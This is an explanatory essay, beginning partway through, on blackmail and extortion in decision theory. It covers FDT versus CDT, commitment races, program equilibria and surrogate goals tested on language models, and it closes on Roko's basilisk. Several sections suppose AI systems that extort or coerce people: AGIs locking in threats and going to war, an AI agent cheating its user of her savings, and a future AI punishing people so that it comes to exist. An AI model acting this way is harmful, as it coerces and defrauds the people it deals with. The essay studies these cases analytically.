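|---|---|
| 1.01 ($100,000 against $99,000) | 50.3% |
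| 1.5 (the stock-trading AI) | 60% |
| 10 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 (mechanical blackmail) | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 99.999% |

Refusing blackmail risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000, so it makes sense only if the predictor is far more accurate than it has to be in Newcomb's problem. There, with the same amounts, the predictor only has to be right slightly more than half the time, because an agent that takes one box gives up $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000.

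An FDT agent applies this comparison even after it receives the letter. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, the blackmailer always writes to payers and mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09 percent of the time. Payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $900 on average, so the agent refuses, even though it knows that the blackmailer has mispredicted it and that it is about to lose $1,000,000. They say the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011 percent. They probably meant 0.11 percent, since refusers would lose $1,100 on average at that rate but only $110 at 0.011 percent. CDT and EDT agents pay once they have the letter, however accurate the blackmailer is.

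A single figure for accuracy can be misleading, because the blackmailer's two kinds of mistake have different effects. Overlooking a payer hurts only her, while writing to a refuser causes the secret to come out. Let a be the chance that a payer gets a letter and b the chance that a refuser does. Refusing is better when b/a is less than d/D, which is one in a thousand here. Suppose a cautious blackmailer writes to only half of all payers and to one refuser in 10,000. Payers then lose $500 on average and refusers lose $100, so refusing is better even though she is wrong about payers half the time. If she has instead committed to writing to everyone, whatever she predicts, then a equals b and a policy of refusing no longer protects anyone.

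A policy of refusal works best against threats that are expensive to carry out. In mechanical blackmail, publication would cost the blackmailer $1,000,000 too, and she stands to gain only $1,000, so she should start the program only if she is at least 99.9 percent sure that the target will pay. If the secret incriminated only the target, she could start it on a hunch, and targets who refuse to pay would receive many more letters.

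She could also ask for less. If she is right 99 percent of the time and threatens damage of $1,000,000, an FDT agent will pay any demand up to about $10,100. That limit falls to about $1,000 if she is right 99.9 percent of the time, and to about $100 at 99.99 percent, so a better predictor can get less out of an FDT agent. A CDT agent that has received the letter will pay any demand below $1,000,000, however good the predictor is.

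### Refusing with the letter in hand

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible. The victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. A defender of FDT will say that people who refuse are unlikely to be threatened in the first place. Schwarz replies that this victim has already been threatened, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

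He concedes that this is a clash of intuitions, which neither side can settle from neutral premises. But he questions whether FDT agents do better. Of two agents who both received the letter, the one that pays loses far less than the one that refuses. FDT agents do better only if we also count the letters they never received.

Suppose 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers face a mechanical blackmailer whose predictions are right 99.99 percent of the time. On average, 9,999 of the payers lose $1,000 each and one of the refusers loses $1,000,000, which works out to $999.90 per payer and $100 per refuser. Schwarz can accept these figures because he compares only the people who receive letters, and every payer among them is better off than the refuser.

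artifax, a commenter on Schwarz's post, argued that it is logically impossible for an FDT agent to get a letter if the predictor is perfect, and merely rare if the predictor is imperfect. Schwarz answered that he had always meant an imperfect predictor. He granted that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he thinks a somewhat better test is which theory gives better results over a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose, although he admits that he can't prove this.

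Refusers are bound to do badly on Schwarz's test, because it ignores how the agent came to be blackmailed, and a policy of refusal can help only by making blackmail less likely. But he is right that the averages don't settle what the one unlucky refuser who is blackmailed anyway should do. They give her a reason to refuse only if she already accepts that she should follow the policy that was best in advance.

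Another commenter, James, pointed out that an FDT agent will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. If ruin is equivalent to losing $100,000, refusing a demand for $1 is better only if the blackmailer is right more than 99.999 percent of the time. Schwarz replied that a blackmailer could in principle be that reliable, and that this is enough for a counterexample. But the example is persuasive largely because $1 is so little, and an FDT agent would pay $1 to almost any blackmailer it was likely to meet.

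Dxu, a user of the forum LessWrong, gave a different reply, suggesting that the person reading the letter may be a hypothetical version of the victim who exists only in the blackmailer's prediction. Soares and Fallenstein similarly describe an agent that refuses as acting as if it couldn't tell whether it was really seeing the virus or was part of the blackmailer's forecast. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

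His answer seems right if the blackmailer predicts people by reasoning about them. If she instead shows a replica of the letter to a replica of the victim, the victim has reason to doubt that it is the original, but this may not be enough to make it refuse. Suppose the victim is a CDT agent that cares only about how much money the original ends up with. If it expects both versions to pay, it is equally likely to be the original or the replica. Refusing would save the original $1,000 if the victim is the replica, but would cost an extra $999,000 if it is the original, so it pays. If it expects both versions to refuse, it can conclude that it is the replica, because the original would never have received a letter. Paying would then cause the blackmailer to start the program against an original that refuses, so the replica refuses too. Both expectations are therefore self-confirming, whereas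 in Newcomb's problem the same kind of uncertainty was enough to make such an agent take one box.

Schwarz has a more technical complaint about how FDT agents evaluate a refusal. Such an agent imagines that its procedure outputs "refuse", but if the predictor is perfect, nobody in the imagined world receives a letter or refuses anything. The value of refusing therefore comes entirely from situations in which the agent doesn't refuse. And since the procedure is a mathematical function with only one actual output, supposing a different output means supposing a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows in ordinary mathematics. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that refuses, since such agents are at least possible. That supposition would be enough for mechanical blackmail, where the blackmailer only needs to predict the behaviour of this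 one target.

Schwarz also thinks that FDT makes an agent's decision depend on too many other people's decisions. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Schwarz concludes that an FDT agent in this position has children and suffers for it, while a CDT agent doesn't. James objected that the father can't have faced the same choice, because the father's existence didn't depend on it in the way the son's does. Schwarz replied that the son only needs reason to believe that he did. Like a victim who refuses after receiving the blackmail letter, the son gives something up for an outcome that is already settled. But no blackmailer is involved, so it is harder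 to see what the son's policy achieves.

Schwarz separates which agents it would be good to build from how it is rational for an agent to act, as do the causal theorists who would cultivate a disposition to one-box. An engineer who expected blackmailers would want an agent that refuses. But the engineer could build a CDT agent with a strong sense of pride, which would rather bring the blackmailer down with it than submit. If the agent values its pride at more than $999,000, it will refuse the mechanical blackmailer because it prefers to, and she will leave it alone. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have produced people who refuse blackmail in much this way.

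James objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategies. A proud agent also doesn't adjust to the blackmailer's accuracy, which is a practical problem. If she is right only 90 percent of the time, the proud agent still refuses and loses $100,000 on average, while an FDT agent pays and loses $900 on average. The engineer could build an agent that feels pride only towards blackmailers who are accurate enough, but he would have to do the FDT agent's calculation himself to decide how accurate that is.

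### Refusal as a commitment

Schwarz's distinction allows for a compromise, in which an agent has good reason to become someone who refuses blackmail even if refusing is irrational when the time comes. Schmied develops this idea in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. He starts from a point both sides accept, that an agent should bind herself to refuse if she can do so before the blackmailer makes a forecast. Since people can't foresee every such situation, he suggests making one general commitment as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. Someone who has made this commitment refuses the mechanical blackmailer, pays the driver who rescued her from the desert, and in practice acts as an FDT agent would.

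On this reading, the refuser acts out of something like loyalty to her past self, and nobody has to claim that refusing is rational once the letter has arrived. Schmied applies the idea to a case adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill, in which the last person in the universe must choose between two transparent boxes. Opening the right box will cover her home in glitter, which will take a few hours to clean up. The left box contains a bomb, which a long-dead predictor put there only if he expected her to choose the right box. He is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. An FDT agent chooses the left box and dies, because the policy of choosing left nearly always spares her the cleaning. Many people find it hard to believe that this could be rational. It is a little easier to imagine someone keeping a commitment that was a very good bet when she made it, even though it has turned out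 horribly.

Philosophers had already asked whether a rational agent can keep a commitment in this way. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that it can be rational to be resolute, which requires acting against one's current preferences. Some are arguments for not reconsidering a decision after making it. Others apply the standard of rationality to ways of deliberating instead of individual actions, so that it is rational to act on a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to an action one would prefer not to take. The second kind would justify refusing even with the letter in hand, but it relies on the inference from the best procedure to the rational act, which Schwarz rejects.

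One reader of Schmied's essay agreed with Schwarz about this step and compared it to the dispute between act and rule utilitarians, since the best rule to adopt may require an action that isn't the best one available. Schmied replied that defenders of FDT make the stronger claim that the seemingly irrational act is itself correct, and that he agrees with them. In his series *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he argues that their view makes sense only with certain metaphysical commitments, which he defends. So he offers the commitment reading only as a starting point for people who find FDT absurd.

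A commitment of this kind works only if the agent will keep it, because the blackmailer predicts what people will do, whatever they have promised themselves. Suppose someone has resolved to refuse but thinks she is equally likely to keep or break her resolution. If she then gets a letter from a blackmailer who is right 99.99 percent of the time, the chance that she will refuse falls to one in 10,000, because the letter is strong evidence that her resolution was never firm enough to protect her.

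The timing of the commitment also matters. As in retro blackmail, a CDT agent will commit to refusing only blackmailers who have not yet copied its code. Schmied's general commitment also covers those who already have a copy, since the agent would have done well to commit earlier. Schmied thinks this difference hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough for it to have an effect. It matters more for the AI in Soares and Fallenstein's example, since anyone who has kept a copy of its original code can use it to predict the AI's behavior.

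## Which side's commitment comes first

The mechanical blackmailer doesn't threaten someone who will predictably refuse. But a threatener who has already committed to her threat won't change course because her victim is likely to refuse, so refusing only brings on the damage.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats work, gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If neither can make commitments, Bob can ignore the threat, because once he has refused, Alice would gain nothing by spending the $500. So Alice needs to commit to pressing the button if he refuses. The table shows how much each ends up with, Alice first.

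| | Bob would pay | Bob would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000, $10,000 | $10,000, $10,000 |
| Alice binds herself to press unless he pays | $11,000, $9,000 | $9,500, $0 |

If Bob commits to refusing and Alice sees this before she acts, she must choose between the outcomes in the right-hand column. She prefers $10,000 to $9,500, so she leaves him alone. If Alice commits first and Bob sees it, he must choose between the outcomes in the bottom row, and he pays. If each commits before learning what the other has done, Alice presses the button, and together they lose $10,500 of their $20,000.

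A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. In one equilibrium, Alice makes no threat because Bob would refuse, and in another, she threatens and he pays. The payoffs don't determine which of these will happen.

### When Alice can't tell who would pay

Suppose Alice can threaten many people like Bob, but can't tell which of them would pay. If a fraction f would give in, threatening everyone earns her $1,000f and costs her $500(1 − f) per target. This is profitable if

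1,000f > 500(1 − f),

which means that more than one third of the targets give in. If 40 percent do, Alice makes $100 per target on average, and the other 60 percent lose everything they have.

Refusers in this population never do better than payers. When more than a third of people pay, refusers lose $10,000 each and payers lose $1,000. When fewer pay, Alice threatens nobody and everyone keeps their money. A person who switches to refusing bears the full risk of the larger loss but barely changes the fraction who pay, so deterring Alice is a public good that people are tempted to leave to others.

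Correlated agents have a better reason to refuse. Suppose half of all targets pay, and a fifth of all targets are payers who reason exactly alike. If this group switched to refusing, only 30 percent of targets would pay, and Alice would stop. Refusing also becomes more attractive if Alice can tell payers from refusers, but when the damage is ten times the demand, her accuracy must exceed the 90.9 percent threshold given earlier.

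Bob could also threaten to retaliate. In the essay, he has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, a refused threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. To profit, she would then need more than 71 percent of her targets to pay. But retaliating would gain Bob nothing once his money was gone, so he has to commit to his counterthreat just as she has to commit to her threat.

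### What "first" means without a clock

Suppose Alice decides in 2020 whether to threaten Bob in 2030, based on her prediction of how he will respond. If Bob will refuse whatever she does, his refusal comes first in the relevant sense, because her decision depends on it. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents who make choices while learning about each other, each on its own subjective timeline. An agent moves second if it learns of the other's commitment before settling its own policy.

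When both sides can predict, each must choose whether to respond to the other or be stubborn. A responsive Alice threatens only people who would pay, while a stubborn Alice threatens everyone. A responsive Bob pays only if Alice would have threatened him even when she predicted he would refuse, while a stubborn Bob never pays. If both are responsive, Bob refuses and Alice leaves him alone. But Alice can then gain $1,000 by becoming stubborn, because a responsive Bob will pay her. Bob can discourage this by becoming stubborn himself, but if both are stubborn, he loses everything.

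The payoffs are those in the table, with "responsive" in place of "makes no threat" and "would pay". Prediction doesn't settle the contest, because the two sides now face the same problem in choosing whether to be responsive. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise finds no obvious solution, even for agents who can simulate each other perfectly.

Being the better predictor can be a disadvantage. If Bob can read Alice's mind but she can't read his, she can commit to an action and be sure that he will notice. His commitments can't influence her in the same way because she can't see them.

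### Commitment races

Kokotajlo calls agents consequentialists if they choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He argues that they are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. They are also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to.

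The game of Chicken is the standard illustration. Two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but they will crash if neither does. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just thrown out his, in which case they crash.

Commitments can be dangerous even when they are well-intentioned. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences (AI systems with abilities as broad as a human's) that each commit to punishing bullies. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, a formula for fair division, while the other uses a different formula, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Because they define bullying differently, they go to war when they meet years later.

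For example, suppose two agents can divide 100 units of energy but get nothing if they fight, and the smaller agent has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is about 67 for the larger agent and 33 for the smaller. If each has committed to the solution that favours it, they demand a total of 117 units, and each sees the other as the bully.

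Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents won't necessarily foresee this and make wiser commitments, because they have a motive to commit before they have become wise. Each benefits from committing earlier, even though they would collectively benefit from learning more first.

An agent could try making a commitment that lapses if the other side has made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, considers this in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). In its example, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. If one system would withdraw its demand on discovering a clash, the other has a reason to demand more, so the first may prefer to stay bound.

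Others object that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people are bad at binding themselves, whereas an AI system could do it by altering its code. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have made any commitment credible. He also expects some AI systems to be harder to retaliate against than humans are. These are reasons to take commitment races seriously, but they don't show how often such races would occur, and Kokotajlo says he isn't certain that they are a big problem.

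### Why choosing a policy in advance may not help

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that an updateless agent isn't safe from these races, even though it chose the policy that looked best in advance. An updateless agent ignores what it learns about its opponent, so the opponent can't manipulate it by moving first. But if its original beliefs were wrong, it has given up the chance to correct them.

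Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Alice has already committed to her threat, and that otherwise she will examine his policy before acting. A policy of paying would cost him $1,000 in either case, while a policy of refusing would cost him 0.05 × $10,000, or $500, on average, so he commits to refusing. Alice thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Bob has already committed to refusing, and that otherwise he will examine her policy. Committing to the threat would gain her 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $500, or $250, on average, so she commits too. Both have chosen the best policy given their beliefs, but because both have committed, Alice presses the button.

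Either of them could have avoided this by checking what the other had done. But others can exploit an agent known to check and give way. Soto points out that thinking about an opponent's incentives can have the same effect as checking, since it may reveal that the opponent is stubborn. An agent worried about this may commit after hardly thinking.

Soto argues that an opponent could still influence an agent that learns everything and then decides which information to use, because the agent's procedure for deciding would itself depend on that information. If the procedure ignored the information, the agent would be updateless again.

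*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a compromise. An agent that discovers a possibility it had never considered revises its original beliefs to include it, then reconsiders its commitments. Alice could withdraw her threat if it had never occurred to her that Bob might be committed too. Soto thinks this helps agents choose sensible partial commitments but doesn't remove the trade-off, though he acknowledges that others disagree.

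Soto also reports Yudkowsky's view that superintelligences would surely be able to coordinate, but replies that their opponents would be equally sophisticated, so the problem gets harder as the agents get smarter. He considers it less likely than not that most superintelligences will converge on one form of updatelessness and coordinate easily. He may be too pessimistic, since he allows that they might learn which kinds of information are safe to have. But an agent's intelligence doesn't guarantee that its earliest commitments were good.

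### Programs that read each other

Neither side needs to rush to commit first if each can read the other's final policy before acting. Tennenholtz studied this arrangement in 2004 as "program equilibrium". Each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then outputs an action. The programs are in equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates the idea with CliqueBot, which cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, both cooperate. If one submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot defects, so neither gains by switching.

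Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem" that extends this to other games. Any payoffs that the players could produce by choosing their actions independently, with or without randomising, can be achieved in some program equilibrium as long as each player gets at least their minimax value. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. Alice's is $10,000, because she can always leave Bob alone, and Bob's is $9,000, because he can always pay.

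Peace and extortion are therefore both possible equilibria, and so are some wasteful outcomes. Suppose Alice's program threatens Bob 10 percent of the time, and Bob's program refuses 30 percent of those threats. Alice averages $10,055 and Bob $9,630, although he loses everything 3 percent of the time. Alice's program always threatens if Bob submits a different program, and Bob's always refuses if Alice submits a different one. Switching would therefore leave Bob with at most $9,000 and Alice with at most $10,000, so neither switches.

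The punishments don't have to be worth carrying out, because submitting the program already commits the player to them. This makes cooperation easy to support, but extortion just as easy. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that every Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises remains an equilibrium when players submit programs, since each can submit one that ignores the other and always takes the same action. Alice can still submit "always threaten", and if Bob expects this, he can do no better than pay.

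The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out that agreeing on one may require the players to agree on what would have happened by default. Two players in Chicken who each expect the other to swerve will both reject a compromise, and players who don't expect this have a motive to claim they do. Players who have to submit programs without agreeing can still submit incompatible ones, so the race to commit first is now over the choice of program.

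### Programs that run each other

CliqueBot is also fragile. If two communities write slightly different versions of it, the versions defect against each other. A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, whatever its code looks like. The simplest way to find out is to run it, but two programs that run each other could run forever.

Oesterheld's 2019 solution was a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, and each program above it copies that move. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, a program that always defects against this one averages 1 + 3ε, compared with 3 for cooperating, so defecting does better only if ε is above two thirds.

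With three players, each program runs two others, and the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by having each program draw a random number of steps, then run the others with altered random inputs that place them at earlier steps. If all the programs can see the same random numbers, this method recovers a folk theorem for any payoffs that give each player strictly more than their minimax value.

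Without shared random numbers, some threats stop working. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who runs off alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer isn't enough to stop a pirate who runs off.

Suppose the first pirate's program runs off three quarters of the time. Each of the other two can detect this at most three quarters of the time, and they can't coordinate when they detect it. Both therefore hire lawyers at once only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they grabbed gold themselves, he would still get more than 10. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no programs that learn about each other only by simulation can keep all three pirates cooperating. A threat that needs several punishers can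 therefore fail even when each is willing to punish.

### When only one side can simulate

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what the other will do. In its main example, a saver considers letting a company's AI system manage her $100,000. If the company is honest, each makes $25,000. If it cheats, it takes $150,000, which includes all her savings. Without simulation, she expects the company to cheat, so she declines and neither gains anything.

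If the saver can simulate the AI system for $7,000, there is a new equilibrium in which the company cheats 7 percent of the time. The saver simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts the system blindly. She averages $16,250 whether she simulates, which costs $7,000, or trusts blindly, which risks her savings. The company averages $25,000 whether it is honest or cheats, because cheating works only the one time in six that she doesn't simulate.

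Cheaper simulation makes the company cheat less, but it doesn't change how often she simulates. At a cost of $1,000, she still simulates five times in six, and the company cheats only 1 percent of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. If the simulator never has to break ties between equally good responses, sufficiently cheap simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation.

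Simulation can also leave both sides worse off. In another of their examples, two people can start a business that earns them 100 each, and one keeps her share in an account with a four-letter password. Her partner could try to guess it, but he would almost certainly fail and go to jail, so they can safely work together. If he can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to start the business.

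Even free and voluntary simulation can hurt the simulator. Here the simulator chooses a row, and its payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always does better with Left, so the simulator plays Down and gets 2. If the column player knows that the simulator will see its choice, it can play Right. The simulator's best response is then Up, so the simulator gets 1 instead of 2 and the column player gets 2 instead of 1.

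The same thing happens to Alice and Bob. In this model, the simulated player effectively moves first. If Alice always simulates Bob and does whatever is best for her given the result, he can safely refuse to pay. If Bob always simulates Alice, she can commit to her threat and he will pay.

But Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes the best response to what it sees, so Alice can't simulate Bob, see that he will refuse, and threaten him anyway. They acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply. The limitation is large for extortion because the assumption rules out a stubborn Alice, against whom refusal fails. They also assume that simulation is always accurate, that only one side can do it, and that the simulated agent can't tell it is in a simulation.

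### Giving the threat a harmless target

Even if nobody can ensure that threats fail, it may be possible to make them less destructive. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) test one way to do this, using surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives to an agent acting for them, so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the person really cares about.

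Suppose Bob lets an AI agent handle his negotiations, and makes it care as much about Alice burning $500 of her own money as about her destroying his $10,000. Alice can now threaten to burn $500 instead, and the agent is just as likely to pay as if she had threatened Bob's money. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she is left with $9,500, the same as if she had pressed the button. But Bob keeps his $10,000, so together they lose $500 instead of $10,500.

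Alice has no reason yet to prefer the new threat, since both cost her the same. To give her one, Bob could make his agent respond the same way to a threat to burn only $490, or make it slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. Alice must also believe that the agent really has the surrogate goal. Bob would be tempted to fake it, because he loses nothing if his agent refuses to pay and Alice burns her own money.

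Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give this goal to language models, using 101 scenarios with paired threats. Simply instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training it on its ordinary responses to threats worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one and responds to the translation without seeing the original. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, and they could only give in or refuse. The equivalent response is less clear when an agent can also call the police or run a counter-campaign.

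A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained otherwise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct another safe Pareto improvement for a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 9 in a crash. One driver can also concede, which is bad for that driver but produces a larger total payoff. With side payments, the drivers can use this larger total to replace every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5.

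| Original outcome | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The new game has the same strategic structure, so the drivers should play it the same way and crash just as often, but each now loses only 2 in a crash. They don't have to agree on who ought to swerve.

Side payments can't achieve this without the option to concede. Every outcome except the crash already has the highest possible total payoff, 6, so neither driver can gain in those outcomes unless the other loses. Making only the crash less harmful would change the drivers' incentives, and they might dare more often.

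Even when safe Pareto improvements exist, agents may disagree about which to adopt. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, propose programs that bargain as usual but renegotiate if the result is wasteful. In the simplest version, each program proposes a better outcome, and the players get the improvement only if the proposals match. Each player may hold out for the proposal it prefers, so the bargaining problem recurs on a smaller scale.

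Agents may also demand more once conflict is less harmful to them. If Bob sets his agent's demands knowing that any retaliation will target the surrogate goal, he has little reason to be moderate. An agent that already has the surrogate goal would be as careful as before, because it wants to prevent the surrogate harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent already in a commitment race may not have time to do this.

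## Threats that nobody sends

The mechanical blackmailer writes to her victims, and Bob knows that Alice has a button, but some people worry about threats they have worked out entirely for themselves. They reason that a powerful agent exists somewhere, or will exist one day, that it wants them to do something, and that it will punish anyone who realised this and did not obey. If they obey, the agent has coerced them without sending anything, perhaps before it exists. People call this acausal extortion, and most discussion of it goes back to a forum post from 2010.

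### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted the argument on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. The forum's account, *Roko's basilisk*, quotes the central passage. Yudkowsky had suggested that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", or human goals as they would develop with moral progress. Roko argued that such an AI might resolve to punish people who had known about risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, which would make a good future more likely. He thought the AI would mainly target those who had considered this argument, because they were best placed to predict what it would do.

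Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. Editors at RationalWiki, which for years was the main source on the affair, thought he was arguing for building one. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a forum user gave the post the name "basilisk" in early 2011. In science fiction, a basilisk is something that harms anyone who perceives it, after an image in a 1988 story by David Langford.

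Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. He wrote at the time that distant blackmailers could have a motive to carry out their threats only if people thought about the blackmailers in enough detail. Roko had also mentioned that the idea had given someone terrible nightmares, and Yudkowsky didn't want anyone else to have them. The ban attracted far more attention than the post had. Many outsiders concluded that the forum's members believed the argument, although most commenters had rejected it.

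Yudkowsky later said he had been very foolish to yell at Roko. He had never thought an AI with humane goals would torture people for hearing about it. He deleted the post because reading it could do nobody any good and because he feared that some unknown variant of the idea might work. In 2014 he wrote that a working version would have to overcome "some pretty huge obstacles", and that as far as he knew the basilisk had never harmed anyone.

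### What would have to be true

The argument is easiest to follow when an earlier agent has the complete source code of a later one. The later agent is programmed to do things the earlier agent likes if she left it a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. She can read this in the code, so if she is certain that the program will one day run, she seems to have as much reason to pay as if it had sent her a demand. The program can't follow causal decision theory (CDT), because a CDT agent wouldn't use resources to punish a choice she had already made, and she could see from its code that it wouldn't.

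Nobody who worries about the basilisk has its source code. For the argument to apply to a real person, five things would have to be true:

1. A threatener exists or will exist, and has enough weight to matter. In other words, its punishments make up a noticeable part of what might happen to the target.
2. The target can work out what it wants.
3. The threatener can tell how this particular target responds to such reasoning.
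4. Carrying out the punishment serves the threatener.
5. Giving in is the target's best policy.

Suppose that obeying costs the target d, and that the punishment would cost her D. Let r be the chance that someone punishes her if she refuses, and c the chance that someone punishes her if she obeys. Obeying is worthwhile only if

(r − c)D > d.

The result depends on the difference between r and c. Believers in the argument stress that D may be enormous, so that even a minute chance of punishment is enough to justify obeying. But if obeying doesn't make punishment less likely, it wastes d, however terrible the punishment is.

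### Threateners who want opposite things

Roko's choice of threatener was strange. Yudkowsky replied that torture and blackmail go against common human values, so an AI that used them would not be the friendly AI he had in mind. The threatener would have to be an AI whose makers got its goals wrong, or something humans had no part in making.

A threatener that people have to build also depends on its victims. A commenter on LessWrong's article points out that the basilisk can't exist unless humans cooperate to create it. If everyone ignores the threat, the basilisk is never built and punishes no one, so each person has a reason to help only if she expects enough others to help. Somebody could still build an AI for other reasons and then find that it punishes people, but that AI would have been built without the threat.

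The target must also know whom to obey. Suppose that AI A would punish people who didn't help to create it, while its rival, AI B, would punish people who helped A. If the chance that A will exist and punish a refuser is one in a million, and the chance that B will exist and punish a helper is 0.9 in a million, then r − c is one in ten million. Helping A is worthwhile if the punishment is more than ten million times as bad as the burden of helping. But if B's chance is 1.1 in a million, helping A makes things worse, and a harsher punishment strengthens the case against helping. Nobody can estimate these chances closely enough to tell which is larger.

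Critics make the same objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the rewards and punishments might be infinite. They point out that some other god might punish people for that belief. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats thought experiments of this kind as implicit religion because they resemble the wager so closely.

The chances are very unlikely to cancel exactly. Most AIs with goals would have some reason to want to exist, and few would have a reason not to. Roko's version is also the best known, so threateners and targets might converge on it. But nobody can follow the instruction "help me to exist" without knowing which AI is giving it. A donation to a research group might help A, B or neither. A person who acts because the chances very slightly favour A will also have to change sides whenever she thinks of another possible threatener.

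Someone who imagines opposed threats from two agents may suffer whatever she does, if both agents exist and would carry out those threats. But a threatener gains only when people know what it wants and do it. If its targets can't work out its demands, or expect a rival to punish them for complying, it has less to gain from punishing anyone.

### Why the threatener would rather bluff

By the time an AI could punish anyone for not helping to create it, it would already exist. Punishment would use up resources and couldn't change what people had done. Most of the forum's commenters rejected Roko's argument for this reason, which is decisive for an AI that follows CDT.

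Yudkowsky accepted that this argument isn't decisive for every decision theory. An agent that can cooperate with its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though its choice doesn't cause the copy to cooperate, might also carry out a threat because people in the past predicted that it would. The hitchhiker who pays after he is safe acts in a similar way. An AI that began as a CDT agent and later bound itself to carry out useful threats would still have no reason to punish Roko's readers, because they made their forecasts long before it bound itself.

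Even an AI that follows another decision theory would prefer that people believe its threat without it having to carry the threat out. Yudkowsky compared this to a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who convinces the other player that she will reciprocate, and then defects. For the basilisk, defecting means leaving everyone alone after collecting the donations. A target has no reason to believe the threat unless she knows the AI well enough to rule out defection.

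The roles here are the reverse of what one might expect from Newcomb's problem. The human is the predictor, and the AI is the agent that must decide whether to give up something small (the cost of punishing) for the sake of what the predictor has already done. Let p be the share of people who obey if the AI really would punish refusers, and p′ the share who obey if it is bluffing. If each person's obedience is worth G to the AI and each punishment costs it C, punishing is worthwhile only if

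(p − p′)G > (1 − p)C.

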